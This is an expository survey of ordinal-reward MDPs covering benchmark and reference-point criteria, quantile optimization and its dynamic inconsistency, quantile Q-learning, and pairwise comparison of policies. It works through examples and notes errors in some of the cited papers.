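This argument has a gap. Weng states A2 for adding one whole reward, but discounted counts are fractions, and the proof needs the axiom to hold for adding fractions too. For example, ranking collections by their number of top rewards, rounded down, satisfies all five axioms as written. But it treats 0.2 and 0.5 top rewards as equally good, which can't happen if collections are ranked by adding up fixed reward values. Extending A2 to fractions rules out this ranking.

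Weng turns the numbers into a benchmark by giving each level above the neutral one a weight equal to the gap between its number and that of the level below. A4 ensures that these gaps are not negative. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights form a distribution. All five axioms hold exactly when some such benchmark reproduces the person's ranking.

In Weng's formula, the neutral level determines how ties count, so choosing it can change the ranking of policies even when all histories have the same length, where merely shifting the zero would have no effect. If the bottom reward is neutral, ties count as wins. If the top reward is neutral, only strict wins count. If the neutral level lies in between, ties count only when the benchmark's draw is above it, and draws of the neutral level itself do not count at all. In the two-state example, with the middle reward neutral and the safe policy as the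 benchmark, every policy therefore scores 0. Even after a designer has picked a benchmark, the choice of neutral level can determine whether the result is to keep the safe policy, switch to the risky one, or be indifferent.

### The benchmark behind ordinary rewards

Every benchmark defines a numeric reward and every numeric reward defines a benchmark, so the criterion also reinterprets ordinary MDPs. When ties count as wins, the designer in the first section who chose rewards of 2, 1 and 0 has a benchmark of half middle rewards and half top ones, because her gaps are equal. The designer who chose 10, 9 and 0 has a gap of 9 below the middle reward and 1 above it, so his benchmark is 90 percent middle rewards and 10 percent top ones. The risky policy scores 0.8 against either benchmark, but the safe one scores 0.5 against hers and 0.9 against his, because the designers disagree about how often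 a middle reward is good enough.

Weng points out that evenly spaced rewards amount to a uniform benchmark. Her benchmark contains no bottom rewards and a third of the uniform one is bottom rewards, but this doesn't change the ranking, because every policy matches or beats a bottom reward. A designer who numbers the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on is therefore maximizing the chance of doing at least as well as a level picked at random from the scale. If there are only two levels, the benchmark is a possibly biased coin toss between them, and the bias doesn't affect which policy is best.

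The uniform benchmark is a level picked at random, so the scores depend on which levels the designer has listed. Suppose she adds levels between bottom and middle that neither policy ever earns. With three added levels, the two policies tie at 0.833. With four, the safe policy wins by 0.857 to 0.829. Even spacing is therefore an assumption, though it can look neutral, because the ranking depends on levels that never occur in any history.

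The idea is older than its use in MDPs. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, started from a person who maximizes expected utility over lotteries with money prizes. Her utility function U rises with the prize, and since its scale is arbitrary, it can run from 0 to 1. U then has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, so there is some random prize V for which U(x) is the probability that V is at most x. The expected utility of a lottery X that is independent of V is then the probability that X is at least V.

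This offers an answer to the old puzzle of why a person who can only rank prizes should have cardinal utilities, with numbers for the differences between them. On Castagnoli and Li Calzi's reading, each comparison between X and the benchmark V is purely ordinal, and the number is the probability that X beats V. The difference in utility between two prizes is the probability that the benchmark falls between them.

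Risk aversion can also be described by the benchmark it implies. A risk-averse person's utility rises steeply at first and then flattens, so her benchmark is usually a low prize. She is content to secure a modest prize because that is usually enough to beat the benchmark. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call such a benchmark pessimistic.

The meaning of V is less clear. They suggest three interpretations: what the person expects to get if she doesn't take part in the choice, a minimum she must reach but does not know exactly, or the prizes she considers normal for someone in her position. They admit that none of these seems "completely convincing" to them.

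Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to Leonard Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the person's own beliefs rather than given in advance. They show that anyone who satisfies his axioms can be described equally well as maximizing expected utility or as maximizing the chance of meeting an uncertain target, so no one could tell the two apart from observed choices. They call the choice between the two descriptions "a question of convenience". They also credit Karl Borch with a closely related approach in 1968.

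Scoring by a target is no longer equivalent to expected utility when the target depends on the same events as the outcome. In Bordley and LiCalzi's example, two portfolios pay an investor the same nominal return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. A fixed utility for that return would treat the two cases alike, but an investor who sets a higher target when inflation is high would not. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) gives axioms for the wider family of criteria that allow such dependence, in which expected utility is the special case of an independent benchmark. LiCalzi also uses a benchmark that varies with the context to explain Allais's paradox. Weng's benchmark is always independent of the policy, so his criterion stays within expected utility and can't reproduce Allais's choices.

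Later uses extend beyond economics. For example, RePEc, an index of economics research, lists a 2009 *Operations Research* article on designing products for reliability among the works citing the 1996 paper.

### Choosing a benchmark

The simplest benchmark is a single level. If ties count as wins, every reward at or above that level counts as 1 and every other reward as 0. In the two-state example, a benchmark of "middle" gives the safe policy 1 and the risky one 0.8, while a benchmark of "top" gives them 0 and 0.8. Weng notes that this method doesn't discriminate much, since it reduces the scale to two values. It suits cases with a real pass mark.

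A designer can also specify a whole distribution as the reference point, such as the uniform distribution or a target like "at least as good as 80 percent middle and 20 percent top rewards".

The third option is a history known to be acceptable. For the robot that crosses dangerous terrain, Weng suggests taking an acceptable path and counting how often each risk level occurs on it. Suppose the path crosses ten zones: seven safe, two mildly dangerous, one dangerous and none very dangerous. The rewards are then 1 for a safe zone, 0.3 for mildly dangerous, 0.1 for dangerous and 0 for very dangerous. The robot therefore prefers one safe and one very dangerous zone, worth 1 in total, to two mildly dangerous ones, worth 0.6. The other two tie rules lead to the same preference.

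Few designers would want such a robot, and it results from using the acceptable path as the benchmark. The difference in score between a level and the next one down equals the benchmark's share at that level, so the levels that a good path avoids get similar low scores. If the path contained no dangerous zones, the robot would not distinguish dangerous zones from very dangerous ones at all. To make the robot careful, the designer would need a path made up mostly of dangerous zones, which is Castagnoli and Li Calzi's point about pessimistic benchmarks. Choosing a good example as the benchmark will usually produce a risk-seeking policy.

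The last option is to use an existing policy as the reference point. In a strategy video game, this could be the policy of a good human player, estimated from recorded games. The planner computes the policy's count vector with the recursion from the previous section, then uses the vector's cumulative shares as rewards. Since the counts depend on where the process starts, the starting state must be known. Suppose the risky policy is the benchmark in the two-state example and ties count as half. On a scale where the bottom reward is 0 and the top reward is 1, the middle reward is worth 0.2 if the process starts in state 1 and 0.6 if it starts in state 2.

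Developers of language models now use this last kind of benchmark routinely, with ties as half. They often compare a new model with a reference model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the win rate equals the average of a "calibrated reward". The calibrated reward of an answer is the chance that the reference model gives a worse one, plus half the chance that it gives an equally good one. If the reference model gives bad, medium and good answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the calibrated rewards are 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. (The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 for this example, but with those numbers the reference model would score 0.635 against itself instead of 0.5.)

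Scoring by win rate instead of expected reward can also change which methods look good. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Earlier theoretical work had found this method statistically suboptimal for expected reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that expected reward means little when the only evidence is comparisons between answers. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier negative result relied on rare answers with very high rewards, which can raise an average a great deal but hardly change a win rate. This is a drawback of the win rate for an evaluator who cares about rare but extreme answers, good or bad.

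The same problem affects Weng's suggestion for cases where the numeric rewards are known but the policy will run only once or a few times. He proposes using the policy with the highest expected reward as the benchmark and looking for one that beats it more often, which he expects to be more reliable. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the safe policy has the highest expected reward. If ties count as half, the planner replaces it with the risky policy, which gains one unit on four-fifths of the draws and loses nine on the rest. Someone who runs the policy only once will usually come out slightly ahead, but she risks the large loss that the original rewards were meant to avoid.

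### Does the benchmark make the choice easier?

An obvious objection is that choosing a benchmark is as hard as choosing numeric rewards. The number of free parameters supports this. If ties count as wins, a benchmark over n levels has n − 1 free shares, but the bottom level's share doesn't affect how policies rank, which leaves n − 2, as many as there are undetermined reward values. In the two-state example, the safe policy wins if the benchmark contains more than four middle rewards for every top one, which is equivalent to the threshold of 0.8. Weng concedes that the method moves the difficulty to the choice of a reference point.

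He replies that numbers derived from a benchmark have a meaning. A designer who takes the numbers from the current policy's record can say where they came from, and others can check the record, whereas a designer who sets the middle reward to 0.9 can only say that it seemed right. Bordley and LiCalzi add that people may find targets easier to describe than utilities. A person can describe a target by sketching a curve of how likely each level is to be good enough, but to state a utility she has to imagine lotteries between the best and the worst outcome.

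The reply works when the goal is to beat the benchmark, as in a game against a known opponent or a contest between two products, because the designer then wants to maximize the frequency of winning. In the robot's case, the numbers also have a clear origin and anyone can check them against the path, but they measure how often an acceptable path crosses dangerous ground, not how much worse it is to cross very dangerous ground. The designer has to judge that severity herself. A benchmark helps only if she adjusts it until the resulting trade-offs look right, which is the same trial and error that produced the driving rewards.

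## Maximizing a quantile instead of an average

A planner with a reference point maximizes the probability of reaching it. If she can't settle on a reference point, she can instead fix a probability and maximize the reward level that she reaches with that probability. This level is a quantile of the policy's rewards, and the median is the best-known example. Weng proposed this criterion for ordinal reward MDPs in 2012, as the dual of his reference point criterion.

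Quantiles are already common where an average would mislead. Banks use them under the name value-at-risk. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) cites Amazon, which tunes its cloud services to the 99.9 percent quantile because it wants nearly all customers to get good service. A good average can hide many who don't. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) gives the example of a doctor treating a cautious patient, who might look for the largest improvement in health that the patient can count on with 90 percent probability.

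### Lower and upper quantiles

Let F(r) be the share of a policy's rewards at level r or below, and G(r) the share at level r or above. The lower quantile at level τ is the lowest r with F(r) ≥ τ. The upper quantile is the highest r with G(r) ≥ 1 − τ. They differ only if F(r) = τ at some level r, which is rare but possible on a scale with few levels. In an example from Weng, the shares at six levels, from worst to best, are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Half of the rewards lie at the third level or below and the other half at the fifth or above, so the lower median is the third level and the upper median is the fifth.

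When the lower and upper quantiles differ, the planner needs a rule for choosing a single level. A pessimist takes the lower quantile and an optimist the upper one. Weng also allows rules that pick a level between the two, as long as the chosen level never falls when both quantiles rise.

At τ = 0 the quantile is the worst reward the policy earns, and at τ = 1 it is the best. With τ = 0.05 the planner maximizes the level that 95 percent of a policy's rewards reach or exceed, which is less extreme than planning for the worst case.

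In the two-state example, the safe policy earns only middle rewards, so its quantile is the middle reward for every τ. The risky policy earns the bottom reward 20 percent of the time and the top reward 80 percent of the time, so its quantile is the bottom reward for τ below 0.2 and the top reward for τ above 0.2. The safe policy is therefore better below 0.2 and the risky one above. At exactly 0.2, the risky policy's lower quantile is the bottom reward and its upper quantile is the top reward, so a pessimist, who maximizes the lower quantile, chooses the safe policy, and an optimist, who maximizes the upper quantile, chooses the risky one.

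A planner who maximizes a quantile chooses τ instead of a number for the middle reward. This planner takes the risky policy if 1 − τ is less than 0.8, while a planner who maximizes expected reward takes it if the middle reward is worth less than 0.8. With three reward levels, each planner has to choose one number. With ten levels, the expected-reward planner has to choose eight numbers, while the quantile planner still has to choose only τ.

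### Why an order is enough

If a designer assigns any numbers to the reward levels in the right order, the median number is the one assigned to the median level. The same is true of every other quantile. Averages lack this property, as the example with the rewards 2, 1, 0 and 10, 9, 0 showed.

The economists Christopher Chambers, in *Quantiles and Medians* (2005), and Marzena Rostek, in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010), studied quantiles through axioms. Weng names two main properties from this work: ordinal invariance, the property just described, and respect for first-order stochastic dominance. The mode, or most frequent reward, doesn't require numerical rewards either, but it can violate dominance. Suppose one policy yields the bottom, middle and top rewards with shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and another yields them with shares of 0.39, 0.3 and 0.31. The second policy dominates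 the first, yet its mode is the bottom reward and the first policy's mode is the middle one.

Together, the two properties rule out almost everything except quantiles. Suppose a rule sums up every distribution by a single outcome, on a scale without gaps. Consider a gamble with only a low and a high outcome. Stretching or squeezing the scale while keeping these two outcomes fixed doesn't change the gamble, so it can't change the rule's answer. Every other outcome moves under some such change, so the answer must be one of the two. By dominance, the answer can only switch from high to low as the low outcome becomes more likely, and it switches at some probability τ. This τ is the same for all pairs of outcomes, because an increasing change of scale can turn any pair into any other.

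Now consider an arbitrary distribution with τ-quantile q. Move every outcome below q down to the worst one, and every outcome above q down to q. This produces a gamble between the worst outcome and q, with a chance of less than τ for the worst, so the rule answers q. The original distribution dominates this gamble, so its answer must be at least q. Moving outcomes up instead, to q or to the best outcome, gives a gamble that dominates the original and whose answer is again q. The rule's answer for the original distribution is therefore q. (What the rule does when the chance equals τ exactly determines whether q is the lower or the upper quantile.)

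### Quantiles of the rewards a policy collects

Weng divides a policy's discounted count vector by its total and takes the quantile of the resulting distribution. He proves that for any given starting state, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. The proof uses the fact that the quantile of a mixture of two distributions lies between their quantiles or equals one of them. The counts of a randomized policy are a mixture of the counts of deterministic policies, so one of those policies has a quantile at least as good.

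To find the best policy, Weng solves a sequence of linear programs, one per reward level, starting from the lowest. Each program minimizes the count of rewards at that level or worse over the visitation frequencies of all policies. The procedure stops at the first level where this minimum reaches τ/(1 − β), a share τ of the total count. That level is the best lower quantile any policy can achieve.

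In the two-state example the total count is 2, so for τ = 0.1 the search stops when the minimum reaches 0.2. The lowest possible count of bottom rewards is 0, from the safe policy. The lowest count of bottom and middle rewards together is 0.4, from the risky policy, so the best 0.1-quantile is the middle reward. But the risky policy has a 0.1-quantile of bottom, so the planner has to use the safe policy from the previous program, which minimized the count of rewards worse than the middle one. Gilbert and colleagues prove the corresponding result for quantiles over histories. For τ = 0.5 the threshold is 1. Both minimums are below it, so the best median is the top reward, which the risky policy achieves.

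Weng also gives a single optimization program for the upper quantile, based on the fact that a quantile minimizes an absolute error that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. He calls the program linear, but its constraints, as printed, contain products of unknown errors and unknown counts, so a standard linear solver could not solve it.

The optimal policy depends on the starting state, which never happens with expected rewards. Weng shows this with three distributions over bottom, middle and top rewards:

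| Distribution | Bottom | Middle | Top | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 | top |
| N′ | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | middle |
| N″ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | bottom |
| Half N, half N″ | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.26 | bottom |
| Half N′, half N″ | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | middle |

Suppose two policies produce N and N′ from some state s. A planner who starts in s prefers N, because its median is higher. Another planner starts one step earlier and takes an action that leads to s half the time and otherwise to a state where every policy produces N″. She prefers N′, because only slightly more than half of the rewards in N are top rewards, and mixing in even a few worse ones moves the median from the top to the bottom. This reversal violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition.

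Xia and Pan (2025) use the same link between quantiles and probabilities in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*. They split the problem into two levels. The inner level finds the policy with the lowest probability of a reward below a target λ, and the outer level searches for the right λ. In the steady state, where the process has run long enough that its starting point doesn't matter, the inner problem is a standard MDP. Xia and Pan give policy-iteration algorithms for it and prove that these algorithms converge.

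### Quantiles over whole histories

Weng's quantile is the right one for a planner who cares about the mix of rewards, but it doesn't predict how a single run will go. It is based on expected counts, so it is the same for a policy that tosses one coin for the whole run and one that tosses a coin at every step. The two are very different for someone who will run the policy only once.

Gilbert and colleagues take the quantile over complete histories instead. Their planner looks for the best history value w such that a run is at least as good as w with probability 1 − τ. This requires a ranking of histories, which a ranking of single rewards doesn't provide. If the planner ranks histories by their discounted sum of rewards, the result again depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the rewards. The table compares the two policies of the two-state example under both versions of the criterion.

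| Quantile taken over | Safe policy wins | Risky policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards collected, any numbers in the right order | τ below 0.2 | τ above 0.2 |
| Histories, rewards 2, 1, 0 | never | always |
| Histories, rewards 10, 9, 0 | τ below 0.75 | τ above 0.75 |

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, every safe history is worth 2, while the worst risky history, which alternates between the top and bottom rewards, is worth 2 + 0.5 + 0.125 + …, or about 2.67. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, a safe history is worth 18, and a risky history is worth more only if the system stays in state 1 on both of its first two steps, which has a probability of one quarter.

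The criterion is purely ordinal only if someone ranks the histories directly, for example by how a trip ended or how much prize money a contestant took home. Gilbert and colleagues also cover this case, assuming that histories fall into ordered classes and using the number of classes between two histories as the distance between them.

Their algorithm is a binary search over the possible values of a history. It picks a value w halfway between the best and the worst and finds the policy with the highest probability of reaching at least w. If this probability is at least 1 − τ, the search continues above w; otherwise, it continues below. With m possible values, the search takes about log₂ m rounds, or about ten for a thousand values.

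Each round is an MDP in which a history that reaches w is worth 1 and any other history 0. The best action depends on the rewards earned so far as well as the current state, because a player who has already passed the threshold can play safe, while one who is far behind must gamble. The planner therefore adds these rewards to the state and works backwards from the last step, using a table that covers every possible value. The table stays manageable when histories are ranked by a sum of numbers, but it can grow quickly when the ranking depends on how often each reward level occurred. A run of 20 steps has 231 possible count vectors with three levels and about ten million with ten.

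Even with no limit on the number of steps, the best policy may depend on more than the current state. Gilbert and colleagues show this with an example in which the planner maximizes the 0.95-quantile of the discounted sum of rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. In state 1 she can gamble or stop. If she gambles, she wins with probability 0.1, receiving 1 and staying in state 1. Otherwise she receives −1 and moves to state 2, where there are no further rewards. If she stops, she receives 1 and also moves to state 2.

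There are two stationary deterministic policies. Stopping at once is always worth 1. Gambling every time is worth −1 with probability 0.9, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 with probability 0.09, and more than that with probability 0.01, so its 0.95-quantile is 0.1. But gambling once and then stopping is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if the gamble wins. This happens with probability 0.1, which is more than the required 0.05, so the 0.95-quantile is 1.9. The planner can't do better, because any higher total needs at least two wins in a row, which has probability 0.01.

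The policy becomes stationary once the state includes her earnings, since she gambles when they are 0 and stops when they are 1. Because τ is high, the optimal policy loses nine times out of ten and has an expected value of −0.71, compared with 1 for stopping at once.

### Plans the planner later wants to change

If this planner wins her gamble, her plan is to stop. But she is back in state 1 with the same options as before, and if she now maximizes the 0.95-quantile of the reward still to come, the best plan is again to gamble once and then stop. The criterion is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best when she reaches its later steps. The same inconsistency explains Weng's median example, where the best action in s depends on whether the planner starts there or passes through it.

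Gilbert and colleagues list three responses, citing Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

A consequentialist planner ignores the past and makes a new optimal plan at every step. In the example she gambles after every win, so her policy has a 0.95-quantile of 0.1. By her original criterion, this is the worst of the three policies, and she would have done better by stopping at once.

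A resolute planner chooses the best policy from the start and sticks to it. She gets 1.9, but after a win she has to turn down a gamble that her own criterion now recommends. Gilbert and colleagues take this approach, and they include past earnings in the state so that their policies keep to the plan. The approach suits a program, which can easily follow a table and whose user cares about the distribution of the whole run. It is harder to defend for a person, or when new information makes the original plan look wrong for other reasons.

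A sophisticated planner also commits at the start, but she chooses a policy by how good it looks both from the start and from every later stage. Gambling once and then stopping is the best policy at the start, but after a win it offers 1 when 1.9 seems possible. Stopping immediately offers 1 at the start, compared with 1.9 for gambling once, but never leads to a second decision. Her choice between these policies depends on how much weight she gives to the later stage. Gilbert and colleagues leave this approach for future work.

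Some researchers avoid the inconsistency by changing the criterion. In a nested quantile, the value of a state is the quantile of the sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state, so an ordinary Bellman equation applies. But this value can be far from the quantile of the total reward. In the example, a single gamble wins often enough that its 0.95-quantile is a win. The value of state 1 then satisfies v = 1 + 0.9v, so v = 10, the total discounted reward of a history in which every gamble wins. The planner gambles forever and believes she has a 5 percent chance of earning 10.

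### Updating the quantile level

Li and colleagues found a Bellman equation for the true quantile by letting τ itself change along the way. Their value function v(s, τ) gives the best lower τ-quantile that any policy can achieve from state s, for every τ from 0 to 1. For an action that leads to state sᵢ with probability pᵢ, and earns rᵢ if it does, the value is

max over q₁, …, qₙ of the smallest rᵢ + v(sᵢ, qᵢ), subject to Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ τ

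where the minimum skips any state with qᵢ = 1, and discounting multiplies each v by the discount factor.

A planner who maximizes the τ-quantile with τ = 0.95 may ignore the worst 95 percent of runs, and she decides how to divide this allowance among the states she might reach. At state i she ignores a fraction qᵢ of the runs, so qᵢ = 1 means she ignores all of them. To find the best division, she starts with qᵢ = 0 everywhere and repeatedly raises qᵢ for the state that currently sets the minimum, until the allowance runs out.

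In the gambling example her budget is 0.95. Writing off the loss uses 0.9 of it and leaves 0.05 for the case where she wins. That case has a probability of 0.1, so she can write off at most half of its runs. After a win she therefore maximizes the median or a lower quantile, and for the median, stopping (worth 1) beats another gamble (worth −1). The total is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, as before. She stops after a win because the lucky start has used up most of her tolerance for bad luck. Li and colleagues explain that, in general, good early results lower τ and make the policy more cautious, and poor results do the opposite.

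One pass through the calculation gives the best value for every quantile level, so a planner can see how much she would give up at one level to gain at another. If the rewards are whole numbers between −R and R, the running time is proportional to AST × max(RT, S), for A actions, S states and T steps. This is no worse than ordinary planning when there are more states than possible totals. If the rewards are not whole numbers, the value functions can become exponentially complicated, and Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards or storing the values only at, say, 10,000 levels of τ. For processes that never end, they prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges, as in ordinary discounted MDPs. They applied the method to deciding when to start HIV treatment.

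They also reply to the charge of inconsistency by arguing that if one policy's quantiles are at least as high as another's at every level τ after the first step, the same holds at the start. This is true, but the condition is first-order stochastic dominance. Two policies that need a quantile criterion to separate them, such as those that produce N and N′, don't satisfy it.

The same approach does not always work for other measures of risk. One example is conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome among the worst share of cases. Earlier work had held that adding a risk level to the state gives optimal policies for this measure if the levels are fine enough. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) show in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the popular versions of this method can fail however fine the levels are. The decomposition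 is correct for quantiles.

In a second paper, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, replace the division of the budget with something simpler. The value of an action at level τ is the τ-quantile of

r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′)

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the random next state and u is a second random number, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. It seems odd to choose the next risk level at random, but the draw only serves to reconstruct a distribution. The best value at level u is at least z exactly when some policy reaches z with a probability of at least 1 − u. The share of draws for which this happens is therefore the highest probability with which any policy can reach z. Taking the τ-quantile then picks the largest z for which that probability is high enough, as the binary search does. When the policy runs, the planner sets the next level herself,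 to the lowest one that can still deliver what remains of the target.

The formula doesn't contain the transition probabilities, so a program can estimate it from experience. But both of these later methods add up numeric rewards, so they are ordinal only when the reward comes at the end. In that case, any numbers that keep the final outcomes in the same order give the same optimal policies.

### Running times

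Gilbert and colleagues timed the backward calculation in each round of their binary search. On random MDPs with 250 to 2,250 states, 5 actions and only 5 steps, the time rose with the number of states. They say the search needs 10 rounds for a precision of 0.001, but the totals in this test can reach 5, so their formula gives 13.

Their second problem was deciding at every step how many servers to keep on in a data centre. The reward combines the quality of service with the cost of power. The state records the numbers of running servers and waiting jobs, which gives 2,700 states for 30 servers. Gilbert and colleagues found the computation times for 20 to 40 servers much more reasonable than on the random problems. All these tests used numeric rewards, so they don't show how the method performs on a large set of histories that someone has only ranked.

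A last test compared the policy with the best 0.1-quantile to the policy with the best expected reward on a random problem with 100 states and skewed rewards. The expected-reward policy relied on a small probability of a high total. The quantile policy gave up that chance to get the highest total it could reach in 90 percent of runs.

### Learning a quantile by trial and error

A learning program doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to find the right threshold and the right policy at the same time. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) does this for problems that end in one of several ranked final states. The program keeps a guess θ of the highest rank it can reach with probability 1 − τ. It runs standard Q-learning with a reward of 1 for ending at rank θ or better and 0 otherwise, so the value of the starting state estimates the probability of ending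 at rank θ or better. If this estimate is below 1 − τ, the guess was too high and the program lowers θ a little. Otherwise it raises θ.

Changing θ changes the rewards, which would disrupt Q-learning if it happened too fast. The two updates therefore run on different timescales, with the steps of θ shrinking faster than those of Q-learning, so that θ is almost constant while the Q-values adjust. Gilbert and Weng also let θ take fractional values, with a partial reward for the final state at the boundary, so that the rewards change smoothly.

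They tested the program on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*. A contestant answers up to 15 increasingly difficult questions and can leave with the money at any point. A wrong answer leaves her with only what she secured at the fifth or tenth question, and she has three lifelines that improve her chances. With τ = 0.3, the program looks for the best result that the contestant can reach with 70 percent probability.

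Gilbert and Weng ran the program for 1 million and for 10 million steps. The estimated probability of success moved towards 0.7, with oscillations that shrank over time, and θ settled near 4, a low rank among the final states. The success rate across all games stayed slightly below 0.7 because the program kept trying random actions 1 percent of the time. They did not compare the result with the exact optimum or prove convergence. They asked whether quantile regression, a standard statistical method for estimating quantiles, could do better.

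Hau and colleagues answered this question in 2024. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate towards each new sample by a fraction of the distance, so it settles at the average. To learn the 0.25-quantile, a program can instead move the estimate up by 0.25 of a fixed step when the sample is higher and down by 0.75 of that step when it is lower. These moves cancel out when a quarter of the samples are lower.

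Where the lower and upper quantiles differ, every value between them balances the moves equally well, so the estimate may wander. Hau and colleagues smooth the rule slightly so that it has a single solution, and prove that their Q-learning converges to it with probability 1 under the usual conditions on the step sizes. This solution is for a smoothed problem with a finite number of risk levels. In their tests with 256 levels, the learned values approached those of exact planning as the number of samples grew, even without the smoothing that the proof requires.

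They also compared the planning version of their method, using 4,096 levels, to several alternatives on seven small problems. The table shows the 0.25-quantile of the discounted total over 10,000 runs. The last column gives the best result among three other risk-averse methods.

| Problem | Hau and colleagues | Expected reward | Nested quantile | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking along a cliff | −9.11 | −9.72 | −86.10 | −9.20 |
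| Inventory, first version | 237.05 | 234.60 | 202.49 | 234.98 |
| Inventory, second version | 968.31 | 957.45 | 953.00 | 957.45 |
| Replacing machines | −2.84 | −2.95 | −20.00 | −2.95 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 3.14 | 0.00 | 3.14 |
| Managing a population | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 |
| Swimming up a river | 50.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Hau and colleagues say their method outperforms all the others on every problem, but on the last two it only ties with the other risk-averse methods. On the inventory problems, it improves on maximizing expected reward by about 1 percent. The nested quantile did far worse than maximizing expected reward on the cliff and machine-replacement problems, so a planner who cares about a quantile can do better by ignoring risk than by using the nested version.

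### What a quantile ignores

The usual objection to quantiles is that they ignore everything on either side of the chosen point. With τ = 0.05, a treatment that kills 4 percent of patients can tie with one that kills nobody. If τ is lowered to 0.01, the planner still ignores a death rate of half a percent. At τ = 0 the planner takes every possible death into account, but a one-in-a-million risk counts as much as a certain one. The criterion also ignores differences above the quantile. At τ = 0.1 in the two-state example, the planner is indifferent between the safe policy and any mixture with fewer than 10 percent bottom rewards, no matter how many top rewards it earns. On a scale with n levels, the criterion sorts policies into at most n classes, so many policies tie.

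Weng counts the same insensitivity as an advantage, because small changes away from the quantile don't alter the optimal policy. The planner only needs to order the rewards correctly near the quantile, and her choices about the scale matter less. Adding levels that no policy earns doesn't change the result, though it can reverse the ranking of policies under a uniform benchmark. Splitting "very dangerous" into two grades also has no effect if the quantile lies well above it.

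Weng suggests breaking ties among policies with the best quantile by choosing the one with the largest share of rewards above it. Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, instead choose the policy with the smallest probability of ending below it. Their rule separates the two treatments by choosing the one that kills nobody, since it has fewer outcomes below the quantile. But tie-breaking applies only among policies with the same quantile, so a treatment with a slightly better 0.05-quantile is still preferred even if it kills 4 percent of patients.

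Li and Sun also let the planner name several quantile levels in order of importance, for example 0.1 for safety and then 0.7 for performance. In the two-state example, the safe policy has the middle reward at both levels, and the risky one has the bottom reward at 0.1 and the top reward at 0.7. A policy that takes the risky action about 38 percent of the time is better than both, with the middle reward at 0.1 and the top reward at 0.7. Weng's result that a deterministic policy is always good enough therefore doesn't extend to two quantiles. But Li and Sun break ties at each level before moving to the next. The tie-break at 0.1 minimizes the share of bottom rewards, which leaves only the safe policy, so the 0.7-quantile never affects the choice. A planner who wants the second level to matter has to skip the tie-break and accept some bottom rewards.

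Conditional value-at-risk averages the outcomes below the quantile, so it reflects differences there that don't affect the quantile itself, such as a few deaths instead of none, or a severe loss instead of a mild one. But averaging requires numerical values for the outcomes, which the planner doesn't have on an ordinal scale.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the planner wants. An operator who has promised good service to 99 percent of customers has already chosen τ, and a quantile measures exactly what she promised. For a rare disaster, no single τ is right, and she does better to limit the disaster's probability directly and maximize a quantile among the policies that meet the limit. Setting the limit requires only an ordering of outcomes and a probability, so she doesn't have to assign the disaster a numerical reward.

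## Comparing policies pairwise, and the cycles that follow

A planner who maximizes a quantile has to choose τ, and one who uses a reference point has to choose a benchmark. If she has only two policies to compare, she can avoid both choices by using each policy as the benchmark for the other. She prefers the policy that is more likely to give the better outcome when one outcome is drawn independently from each. Weng considers this rule a natural extension of his reference point criterion, but he rejects it because its preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

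### The winning probability

Let X be a draw from policy p and Y a draw from policy q. The winning probability of p is the chance that X is better than Y, and its margin over q is

φ(p, q) = P(X better than Y) − P(Y better than X)

The planner prefers p if the margin is positive. Ties drop out of the difference, so she doesn't need a tie rule.

In the two-state example, the risky policy beats the safe one whenever it gets a top reward, so it wins with probability 0.8 and loses with probability 0.2. Assigning the rewards any numbers that preserve their order gives the same result.

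These are draws of single rewards. If the planner instead compares whole histories by their discounted sums, the result again depends on the numerical values of the rewards, as it does for quantiles. The risky policy always wins with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but it loses by 0.75 to 0.25 with rewards of 10, 9 and 0.

The criterion has no parameter to adjust. A gamble between the top and bottom rewards beats a guaranteed middle reward whenever the chance of the top reward exceeds one half, no matter how bad the bottom reward is. A treatment that cures 51 percent of patients and kills the rest therefore beats one that leaves everybody mildly ill.

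### A cycle of three policies

Weng adapts the following example from Patrice Perny and Jean-Charles Pomerol. It has five reward levels, with r₁ the best, and three policies.

| Reward level | N | N′ | N″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ (best) | – | – | 49% |
| r₂ | 51% | – | – |
| r₃ | – | 100% | – |
| r₄ | – | – | 51% |
| r₅ (worst) | 49% | – | – |

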